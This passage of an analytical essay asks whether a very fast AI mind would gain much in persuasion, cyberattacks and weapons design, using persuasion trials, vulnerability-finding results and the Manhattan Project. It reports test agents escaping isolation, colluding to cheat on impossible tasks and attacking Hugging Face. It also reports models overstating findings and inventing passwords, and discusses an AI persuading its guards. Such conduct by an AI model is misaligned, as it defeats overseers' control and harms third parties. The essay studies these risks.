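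Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested persuading models with reasoning switched on and off in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, but used AI models as the audience instead of people. Reasoning privately before writing changed three models' success rates on factual questions by −8.7, −2.4 and +1.7 percentage points. Showing the reasoning to the audience helped much more, raising success in one comparison from 46% to 66%. But meaningless padding of the same length raised it to 62%, and stating the conclusion repeatedly raised it to 71%.

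People would presumably notice a page of padding, so these results are weak evidence about human audiences. They are more relevant to a captive like Vinge's if its guards use AI to screen its messages. Zhao and colleagues found that models were harder to talk out of a correct answer when they reasoned before responding, so the guards could benefit from having their own models do the same.

### Changing opinions over months

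A campaign could also send many small messages over months, each too slight to attract notice. Whether that works depends on how long the effects last and whether they add up. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. In the 2026 experiments, 2,782 of the participants rated the same policies again after five to ten months. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months.

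An average shift of 1.9 points from 14 minutes of conversation is small but not negligible. Most of the movement may be among people who still end up on the same side, so it does not mean that 1.9% of people would change their vote. If 12 monthly conversations each produced another lasting shift of 1.9 points, the total would be enormous, at about 23 points. But the other 11 would add nothing if the first had already moved everyone who was open to lasting change. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the subjects for future research.

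Speed of thought helps little in a slow campaign. A fast mind would still have to wait until the end of each month to learn whether the last month's messages had worked. More detailed planning would not replace those results if societies are as hard to predict as Amodei suspects. Many minds of ordinary speed could send the same messages on the same schedule.

To get people to act, the mind would also have to measure how its messages affect behaviour, not just opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 people and found that AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But they found no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. A campaign that refined its messages by asking people for their opinions could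 therefore persuade many people who still took no action.

### Influence operations that AI companies have found

AI companies watch for customers who use their models for covert propaganda. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It rates most of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six, where one means the content stays in a single community on one platform.

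| Operation, as Anthropic describes it | Scale of the effort | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | batches of 50 posts | One |
| French advertising agency selling influence | 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Two |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | about 1,000 fake accounts | Two |
| Iranian opposition movement in exile | profiles drawn from over 500 channels | Two |
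| Iranian state institutions | campaigns across more than 100 channels | Three |
| Party supporter in Bangladesh | at least 300 false stories | Three |
| Operation linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | about 300 influencer accounts | Three |
| Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic | daily broadcasts | Four |

Most of the content attracted little or no genuine engagement. The widest reach came through state media that already had an audience, as in the Central African Republic. The ninth operation, which has no rating, also relied on such outlets. Staff and contractors used Claude to write copy for Russian state media, and the results ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to material that was broadcast.

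OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports a similar outcome for two operations that probably originated in China. One blamed data centres for higher electricity bills and the other attacked American tariffs. OpenAI placed both in category one because most posts received little or no response. OpenAI's earlier report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), notes that the groups behind such operations typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

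In these cases, AI made content easy to produce but did not bring in readers. If each of the French agency's 8,913 articles took a person an hour to write, a mind running a million times faster could have written them all in 32 seconds, but the sites would have had just as few readers. The mind might have written better articles, but that would not have persuaded people who never opened them.

These reports may understate what AI can do for propaganda. The companies see content while customers are making it but need other evidence to learn what happens afterwards. They also stopped some operations that had not yet built an audience. A campaign that passed for ordinary public opinion would be the least likely to appear in a report. The Breakout Scale measures how far content spreads, not whether anyone believes it. Coordinated accounts might also work differently from a single persuader, by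 making an unusual view look common, and one-to-one conversations do not test that.

### Crowded attention and well-placed people

The people in the trials had agreed to take part, and the 2026 experiments paid them about £12 an hour. Outside a study, a persuader has to compete for those 14 minutes with everything else a person could be doing. Online messages vary far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so a mass campaign may gain more from reaching more people than from better wording.

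A short message can be quite persuasive if people read it. In the 2025 study, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message from the same model. The message thus had about two thirds of the conversation's effect and took 50 seconds to read, while the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A persuader therefore gets most of the benefit from the first minute of attention, and a faster mind can add little in the remaining eight.

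Distrust of AI seems to protect people from persuasion less than one might expect. An experiment with 1,523 people in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant link between how much people trusted language models and how far the models persuaded them. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, however, some of the people who had not changed their minds said the AI lacked objectivity, and distrust could grow if people came to associate AI messages with fraud.

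Rival persuaders probably matter more, because voters hear from several sides, whereas participants in the trials talked to one persuader at a time. If two campaigns used equally good chatbots, their effects might largely cancel out. A mind running a million times faster than a human would have little advantage in speed over an ordinary chatbot that already replies within a second and gives people almost as much as they can read. To win, it would need better arguments or access to people its rival could not reach.

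The best reply to this scepticism is that a dangerous mind may need to persuade only a few people, such as an engineer with the right password or the members of a committee, rather than the public. A message gets attention more easily when reading it is part of someone's job. The mind could also prepare at length for each person, as with Vinge's guards.

Some of the operations Anthropic found were aimed at individuals. The operation it linked to Emirati officials compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on United Nations investigators, and wrote testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic could not confirm that this material reached the people it was meant to influence. The Iranian exile group had Claude imitate a real activist in live conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know about the imitation. This is a different kind of danger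 from a stranger's good arguments, because it exploits the contacts' existing trust in the activist.

The trials give only indirect evidence about such targets. The chatbots outperformed human persuaders by 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and by 7.0 among those who knew less, and officials usually know their subject well. Moving someone a few points on a policy question is also much easier than getting a guard to open a door, and nobody in the trials had to risk a job or break a rule.

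A persuader has an advantage when only one of several people needs to agree. If each of 12 officials independently has a 10% chance of agreeing to a request, the chance that at least one agrees is 72%. If at least seven must agree, the chance is about one in 20,000. Each official approached may also report the request, and a fast mind cannot take back a message that a suspicious official has already forwarded to a colleague.

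## Vulnerability discovery: the record of deployed systems

Someone looking for flaws in a program can usually work on a private copy and fail a thousand times without alerting anyone, whereas a persuader may get only one chance with a suspicious official. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make software do something its owner would not allow, such as crash or hand over data. An exploit is a working attack that uses a vulnerability.

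Finding vulnerabilities suits a fast mind better than most work. Source code is text, so the mind can read it at its own pace. The experiments run on computers and need no animals, factories or deliveries. Tests often produce a clear result immediately. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that they concentrated on memory-handling errors partly because a standard tool can separate real errors from imagined ones. Their team at Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 flaws that an earlier model had found in the Firefox browser, and all 112 were real.

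But the computers that run the tests do not speed up, so a mind running a million times faster would face the same long waits as the one Cannell imagined. Suppose a human researcher thinks for a minute, runs a test, and then repeats both steps. The table shows how much sooner the fast mind would finish the same series of tests.

| Length of each test | Wait in subjective time | Gain over the human researcher |
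|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 17 minutes | 57,000 times |
| 1 second | 11.6 days | 61 times |
| 1 minute | 1.9 years | 2 times |
| 1 hour | 114 years | 1.02 times |

The mind could do better by planning thousands of tests in advance and running them on many machines at once. It could also trace the program in its head, but at one instruction per subjective second it would trace a million instructions per real second, while an ordinary processor executes about a billion. Tracing would save time only if the mind could tell which short stretch of code mattered and skip the rest.

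### The AI Cyber Challenge

The American defence research agency DARPA held a two-year competition for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that seven teams' systems competed in the final. They examined 54 million lines of code from real software, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws.

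| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

DARPA initially counted 70 planted flaws, so early press reports give lower success rates. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each successful task cost about $152. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the total cost of the final at $359,000, including $82,000 for 1.9 million queries to language models. More than three quarters of the money therefore went to other computing, probably much of it to running and testing the software. That would fit the idea that testing is a large part of the work even for a machine.

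The systems clearly did many things at once, since three teams each scored on three different tasks within a single minute. The runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025), says its system scored less than five minutes into one task and made over 100,000 requests to language models. According to Cybersecurity Dive, each team had four hours of cloud computing time. If the system made all those requests in that time, it averaged about seven a second, too many for a single chain of reasoning.

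It is harder to tell how fast any one chain was. We have no human time for the same tasks to compare with the 45-minute average, so we cannot calculate a speedup factor. We also cannot tell how much of the improvement between the two rounds came from more skilful systems and how much from more computing, because the tasks changed too.

### What Claude Mythos Preview found

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers. Carlini and colleagues report that it found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

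Anthropic found these flaws by running many copies of the model, each examining a different part of a program. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and found the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen others. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. The runs did not depend on one another, so a thousand minds of ordinary speed could do them as quickly as one mind a thousand times faster.

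Mythos Preview exploited software flaws far more often than Claude Opus 4.6, the model before it, in about the same number of attempts. Most of the difference was therefore probably due to skill rather than to running more copies. Anthropic gave both models several hundred attempts to turn known Firefox flaws into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice and Mythos Preview 181 times. In another test, each model had one run at each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software. Mythos Preview gained full control of ten programs and Opus 4.6 of none. Some of the difference could come from Mythos Preview reasoning for longer in each run.

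A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that plays and converts video, also suggests that skill mattered more than speed. Researchers had for years used automated tools that feed FFmpeg millions of random files and watch for crashes. These tools work much faster than any person but don't understand the code, and they missed the flaw. Human reviewers missed it too.

Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model one evening to find a serious vulnerability and had a working exploit the next morning. The model took at most one night, and many human experts would need longer.

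Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and criticizes Anthropic for asking for trust instead of releasing details. That denial is compatible with the Firefox result, which measured the ability to exploit known flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so the comparison does not settle whether Mythos Preview is better at finding vulnerabilities.

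The model also seems to exaggerate how serious its findings are. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity also reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received five findings, of which one was a real vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. Garrity has a commercial interest, since he works for a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, but his figures come from Anthropic's own published ledger. Even if half of the findings rated serious turn out to be minor, thousands of serious ones would remain.

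### A simulated network

Attacking an organisation takes more than one flaw. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimated that this would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer version also completed a second network in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

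Each attempt was one long run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the runs were independent and that the program condensed earlier text as each run grew. The number of completed steps kept rising as AISI allowed more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million, and AISI expects a higher limit to help further. So longer work in a single chain improved results here, without help from a team. Mythos Preview's six-step lead over Opus 4.6 at the same limit is better evidence of skill.

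AISI gives token limits but no calendar times, and the times cannot be worked out from the limits. A model writing 100 million tokens at 50 a second would need 23 days, but most of the tokens in such a run may be text the model reads, which takes much less time. A person thinking at five tokens a second, as assumed earlier, gets through 360,000 tokens in 20 hours, and the limit is almost 280 times that. A model that used the whole limit could process text hundreds of times faster than a person thinks and still take 20 hours to finish.

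An attacker who can retry needs much less reliability on each attempt. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success. But this works only if failures have no consequences, as in the simulation, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also started the model inside the network. AISI says it cannot tell from these results whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended organisation.

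AISI also tracks models' time horizons on cyber tasks at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which amounts to almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both did substantially better than either trend predicted, but AISI does not know whether they mark a new trend.

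As with METR's horizons, these doubling times reflect skill more than speed. Every model has the same limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, so the newer ones did not improve by using more tokens than the limit allowed older ones. The measure also has little room left to show improvement, because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all of them every time. Most of the human times are experts' estimates, not measurements.

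### Speed and numbers in real attacks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important decisions.

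At its peak, the operation made several requests a second, which no human operator could match. That rate is the combined throughput of many copies of Claude working on several targets at the same time. If 50 copies together made five requests a second, for example, each would make one every ten seconds. Anthropic does not say how many copies there were, so the serial speed of each is unknown.

In a typical sequence described in the report, the AI worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage. At the midpoints of these ranges, the AI took 150 minutes and the person took six. If the AI's work had taken no time, the sequence would have been 26 times faster. A faster mind would gain less than that, because the AI spent part of its time waiting for the victims' computers to respond.

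The attackers could have removed the human review, but they had reason to keep it because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that did not work. A mind that made the same mistakes a million times faster would give its operators far more claims to check. It could test the passwords itself, but only as fast as the victim's system allowed, and repeated failures might attract attention.

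The defenders were also slow compared with a mind running a million times faster than a human. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them but took ten days to map the operation, which is more than 27,000 subjective years for such a mind.

An incident in July 2026 gives better evidence about large numbers of agents. OpenAI was testing its models on hacking exercises, some of which had mistakenly been made impossible. The agents attempting them were supposed to be isolated from one another, but many found a way to exchange messages and began working together to find a way to cheat. Some then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part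 in the attack. The first message appeared on the evening of 8 July. The attack began on 11 July and wound down the next day, as many of the agents' runs ended.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents reached milestones that none of them could have reached alone. This was partly because some agents risked failing their own task by trying experiments that could teach the others something. This advantage comes from running agents in parallel and doesn't depend on the total amount of thinking. A single fast mind with one task to attempt would have had to stop after the first experiment that went wrong, however many years it had spent preparing.

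The group also had the usual problems of large teams. One agent took on coordination and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. It noted "too many duplicate efforts", the loss that economists try to capture with λ. Even so, 700 agents cooperated on one project, far more than in the controlled experiments on teams.

Nobody compared the 1,200 agents with a single agent given the same total reasoning, so the incident cannot show which would have done better. Skill must have mattered too, but measuring how much would take a trial with equal numbers of weaker agents. OpenAI also withheld some figures about the length of the agents' records, which makes it difficult to estimate how fast each agent thought. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that they describe as often unreliable. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on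 Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covered the release of the findings on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack.

### Time to exploit and time to patch

When a software maker learns of a flaw, it writes a patch, which every organisation using the software then has to install. Attackers try to exploit the flaw before that happens. Google's security researchers measure the average time between the release of a patch and the first known exploitation of the flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this average was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means that exploitation routinely starts before a patch exists, as Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) explains.

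Almost all of this fall happened by 2024, well before Mythos Preview, so AI of that kind cannot have caused it. The average also covers only exploited flaws, and attackers may pick the ones that are quick to use.

Installing patches takes much longer. In Verizon's annual study of data breaches, the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43 (SecurityWeek, 2026). Organisations fully patched only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier, and the typical organisation had 50% more of these flaws to patch. The data end in October 2025, so they too predate Mythos Preview (Positive Technologies, *Verizon DBIR 2026*, 2026). Abbasi, whose company contributed more than a billion patching records to the study, writes in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) that defenders are working harder than ever and still falling behind.

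Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* quotes an American health research official who put the average time to patch at 491 days in health care, compared with 60 to 90 days elsewhere. The 45 minutes that the AI Cyber Challenge systems needed to produce a patch is less than 0.01% of those 491 days.

Slow patching also limits what an attacker gains from thinking faster. If an attacker takes two days to work out how to exploit a flaw after its patch is released, and the victim installs the patch after 43 days, the victim is exposed for 41 days. An attacker who needed no time would extend this to 43 days, an increase of only 5%. If the victim patched within three days, the same improvement would triple the exposure, from one day to three. The attacker's speed therefore matters most against organisations that patch quickly. Against the rest, finding more flaws helps an attacker more than exploiting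 each one sooner, and parallel copies can find flaws as well as a fast mind can.

Anthropic's effort to get the vulnerabilities it found fixed shows how far repair lags behind discovery. The May figures for reports and patches come from Openwall (2026), a security mailing list that quoted the company's public dashboard. The later figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026), which tracks each stage of the process.

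| Open-source flaws found by Claude models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Average per day between the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |

At the average rate since May, maintainers would take almost four years to patch the flaws already reported. Reporting the rest would take Anthropic more than four years. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, estimated the backlog at about 2.4 years in June, so it has been growing. Outside experts reproduce some of the flaws and judge their severity before Anthropic reports them, and Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step. It sent maintainers 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without that review. By November, the experts had confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed.

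Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write the patches. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to fix. The count of patches is probably too low, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Some findings may also never need a patch. These effects are far too small to explain a thirtyfold difference between flaws found and flaws patched each day. A faster model would widen the gap unless it also did the reviewing and patching.

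### Whether defenders can use the same speed

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the end. When automated testing tools became widespread, people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws faster. Attackers did, but developers now depend on the same tools to keep software secure. Defenders also have advantages that attackers often lack, such as access to the source code and the right to change it.

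Some evidence already supports this view. Mozilla's 271 fixes went into a single version of Firefox. According to Anthropic's update on Project Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders early access to Mythos Preview, a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Businesses using another Anthropic tool, which runs on the less capable Claude Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. That is about 100 a day, roughly 30 times the rate for the open-source flaws in the table. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to the businesses fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers to do it. All these figures come from Anthropic or its partners, and they don't show whether break-ins became rarer.

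The evidence from the Cyber Challenge is more independent, but mixed. The systems repaired 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found. They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11, all in programs written in Java. They patched none of the six they found in programs written in C, a language common in operating systems. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the finalists had found another 83 vulnerabilities in widely used software by March 2026, when a follow-up programme ended. DARPA had paid them partly for working with the software's maintainers, which suggests it did not expect finding flaws to be enough.

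A defender also has to close every serious flaw, because an attacker may need only one. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws, and the defender and attacker each find half of them independently. The defender patches all 50 it finds, but about 25 of the attacker's 50 will still be open. If each side found 90, about nine of the attacker's would remain open, so the attacker could still get in even though both sides had become much better. The defender wins only by finding nearly every flaw or by limiting the damage that one flaw can do. AISI's advice to organisations includes strict access controls and thorough activity logs, which help even against flaws that nobody has discovered.

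How much a defender gains from speed depends on who controls the software. A company that runs a service on its own computers can write a patch, test it and install it everywhere itself, and so can remove much of the delay. The maker of a program that runs on other people's machines has to wait for them to install the patch, and a hospital may first have to check that the patch will not interfere with its equipment. Finding flaws before software is released avoids this wait, because customers have nothing to update yet. That would protect new programs but do little for old equipment that nobody updates.

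## Weapons design: which steps were thinking and which were waiting

A software company can send customers a finished patch within minutes, but most weapons have to be built from physical materials. The best-documented case is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Theoretical physics was a smaller part of the project than popular accounts suggest. If it had been the main part, a mind running a million times faster than a human could have done most of the work within a day.

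### What the Manhattan Project spent its money on

The project cost about $1.9 billion through 1945. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks this down by site, using figures from the official history. The table groups the sites by purpose.

| Purpose | Cost in millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Producing nuclear material (Oak Ridge and Hanford) | 1,552 | 82% |
| Raw materials and heavy water | 130 | 7% |
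| Research outside Los Alamos | 97 | 5% |
| Designing, assembling and testing bombs (Los Alamos) | 74 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |

The accounts do not separate theory from experiments, or either from assembly and testing, but all research and design together came to only 9% of spending. Even this includes a lot of building. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) cites figures showing that half of the spending at Los Alamos went on plant, which probably means construction and large purchases. Across the whole project, plant took 73%. Wellerstein, a historian, suggests that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research, and quotes Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, telling Congress in 1945 that scientists alone could not have produced it.

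Money is a poor measure of time, since a cheap calculation can hold up an expensive factory. Some of the money also went to alternatives that might not be needed. The project's leaders backed several ways of making nuclear material at once because they did not know which would work, and they spent $27 million on heavy water as a backup that they hardly used. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) estimate in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that the uranium bomb took two thirds of the project's money and workers. A mind that could have known in advance that the plutonium bomb would succeed might have saved most of that. But much of the uncertainty was about how new materials and machines would behave, and more thought would not necessarily have settled it.

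### How much time instant thinking would have saved

The army formally set up the project in August 1942, and it took about three years to produce four bombs. The table gives low and high estimates of how many months instant thinking would have saved at each stage of work on the plutonium bomb.

| Period | Main activity | Length in months | Saving, low | Saving, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 1942 – Feb 1943 | Theory, small experiments, planning | 6 | 3 | 6 |
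| Feb 1943 – Sept 1944 | Acquiring land, designing and building the first large reactor | 19 | 2 | 7 |
| Sept 1944 – Feb 1945 | Producing the first plutonium | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Feb – Aug 1945 | Producing more, experiments, assembly, testing | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | 36 | 6 | 16 |

The low estimate assumes that half of the early months were spent waiting for experiments and decisions, and that most later design work overlapped with construction. According to the National Park Service (2023), crews built the reactor without precise blueprints. Finishing the drawings sooner would have saved little time if crews were already pouring concrete. Similarly, scientists at Los Alamos had to abandon their first design for the plutonium bomb in 1944, but they had a new one ready by the time there was enough plutonium to test it.

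The high estimate assumes that complete plans would have existed when the project began, so the builders could have skipped nearly all of the gap between acquiring the land and starting to build the reactor. That gap was four months if construction began in June 1943, according to the National Park Service, or eight if it began in October, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2020). The high estimate uses the longer gap and leaves only one month of it for preparing the site, which is generous. It also assumes that theorists would have foreseen a problem that temporarily shut the reactor down soon after it began operating.

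Both estimates keep the same builders, factories and experiments, all working at their historical pace. On these assumptions, the project would have taken 20 to 30 months instead of 36 and finished between April 1944 and February 1945. Waiting therefore made up between 56% and 83% of the project, and faster thinking could have made it at most 1.2 to 1.8 times faster. A mind running a million times faster than a human would have lived through about 900,000 subjective years while builders put up the reactor. Both estimates are judgements from a handful of dates, and a historian who knew the daily records might move them by several months.

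A recollection in Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age* supports a saving near the top of the range. According to it, the physicist Edward Teller said that the project chose the wrong way to enrich uranium in 1942, and that this delayed the end of the war by about a year. This is a second-hand account of one participant's opinion, and the method Teller preferred had not yet worked on a large scale either.

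Speed looks more useful if we count from 1939, when physicists began working on the idea. Popp and colleagues think that a well-funded programme could have done the three years of basic research before August 1942 much faster. As evidence they cite the memorandum in which Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls explained why a bomb was feasible, which they apparently wrote in a few days in the spring of 1940. If measurements and government decisions really needed 6 to 18 months of those three years, instant thinking would have cut the whole effort from 72 months to between 26 and 48, and the first bomb would have been ready between late 1941 and the middle of 1943. That schedule also requires a government willing to pay for enormous factories on the basis of a theory.

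In July 1941 a British committee thought a bomb could be ready in about two years, but it took four, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The committee's forecast is close to the estimate of 20 to 30 months for the building stage, but it is only weak support because people who plan large projects are often too optimistic.

The German case shows that thinking can matter more to a project than the share of time it takes suggests. Popp and colleagues argue that German scientists never worked out how a bomb would function, so their government never had a basis for starting a bomb programme. They think Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a determined effort by about mid-1940. Wellerstein says Germany's failure to reach large-scale production mattered more than any gap in its scientists' understanding. Both can be right. Amdahl's law compares a slow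 and a fast worker on the same project, so it doesn't cover cases where the slow one never sees a reason to start.

Most of the waiting was also needed only for the first bombs. According to Popp and colleagues, by the end of 1945 Hanford could supply enough plutonium for another bomb about every ten days.

### The Soviet programme and stolen designs

Soviet scientists got much of the thinking behind their bomb from spies. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, passed them a sketch of the American bomb. The historian David Holloway believes that stolen secrets saved the Soviet programme months or even years, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies*, the historian John Earl Haynes says that the Soviets avoided approaches that had failed for the Americans and needed only a fraction of the time, money and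 workers.

The dates make the claim about time hard to accept. The Soviet government launched its full-scale effort in August 1945 and tested its first bomb in August 1949, so it took four years with the American design in hand, a year longer than the Americans had taken without one. The Soviet Union was recovering from a devastating war, had to find enough uranium, and spent time checking what its spies sent. But the spies had also supplied experimental results, which a fast mind working alone would have had to wait for. The Soviet record is therefore consistent with waiting taking up a large share of the time, though nobody can say how long the programme would have taken without espionage.

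### Simulation in place of nuclear tests

A fast mind could avoid some of the waiting if it could replace tests with calculation. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, after 1,054 tests in 47 years. For more than three decades afterwards, its laboratories maintained the existing warheads by inspecting them, running experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and simulating the rest on computers. Officials call this work stockpile stewardship.

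Maintaining nuclear weapons without test explosions required far more computing power than the laboratories had in 1992. In the mid-1990s the Department of Energy set out to get a computer that could perform 100 trillion operations a second, and had one about ten years later. El Capitan, a more recent machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has exceeded 1.7 quintillion operations a second, or 17,000 times as many. The laboratories also needed new experimental equipment, including a giant laser that took 12 years to build.

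Past tests were just as important, because scientists could check their programs against the results, much as AlphaFold's developers relied on protein structures that others had measured. Stewardship mostly deals with weapons close to those already tested. The American government says that even its planned new warhead, the W93, will rely on previously tested nuclear designs. So three decades of stewardship are good evidence that simulation can replace tests of a familiar weapon, but much weaker evidence that it can replace tests of an unfamiliar one.

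A full test is not always necessary, though. The scientists at Los Alamos were confident enough in the Hiroshima bomb to let the air force drop it without one, but they still had to wait for the uranium.

Stewardship researchers also shortened a wait they could not eliminate. To learn how plutonium changes over many decades, they made samples that age much faster than normal. The measurements still took years, but waiting for ordinary plutonium to age would have taken most of a lifetime.

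### Advice and hands-on work in biology

In 2022, researchers used drug-discovery software to generate thousands of candidate toxic molecules in a few hours, but made none of them. Mitre (2025), of the research organisation RAND, warned a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* that advanced AI might act as a "malicious mentor" to people without expertise. But Mitre also noted that knowing how to build a weapon is different from building it.

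Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much an AI adviser helps beginners in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, with some of the models' usual safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that was not significant.

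The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with language models did get further through the work, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. It also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimate that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

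Faster answers would hardly have helped. Participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, so if each reply took half a minute, they spent less than 5% of a four-hour session waiting. Better answers might have helped more, because the models often recommended the wrong materials. People who used the models made their first requests for materials sooner than those who didn't, but asked for the right ones no more often. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in words.

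The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would add to the waiting in a real project. But its participants were beginners, and an expert might get more out of the same advice. Models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence of how much late-2026 models would help.

### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced much shorter design cycles. A workshop builds small drones, soldiers fly them, and within weeks or months the enemy finds a way to jam the radio link. The soldiers send back reports and video, and the workshop changes the radio or the software. Both sides also use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect. The enemy then looks for a way to counter the new design.

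Suppose the enemy introduces a new kind of jamming every six weeks, and a drone workshop needs three days to think of a response and seven to build and deliver new parts. Instant thinking would cut the response from ten days to seven, so the drones would work for 35 of every 42 days instead of 32. If new software were enough and took only a day to install, the response would fall from four days to one. That is four times as fast, but the drones would again gain only three working days.

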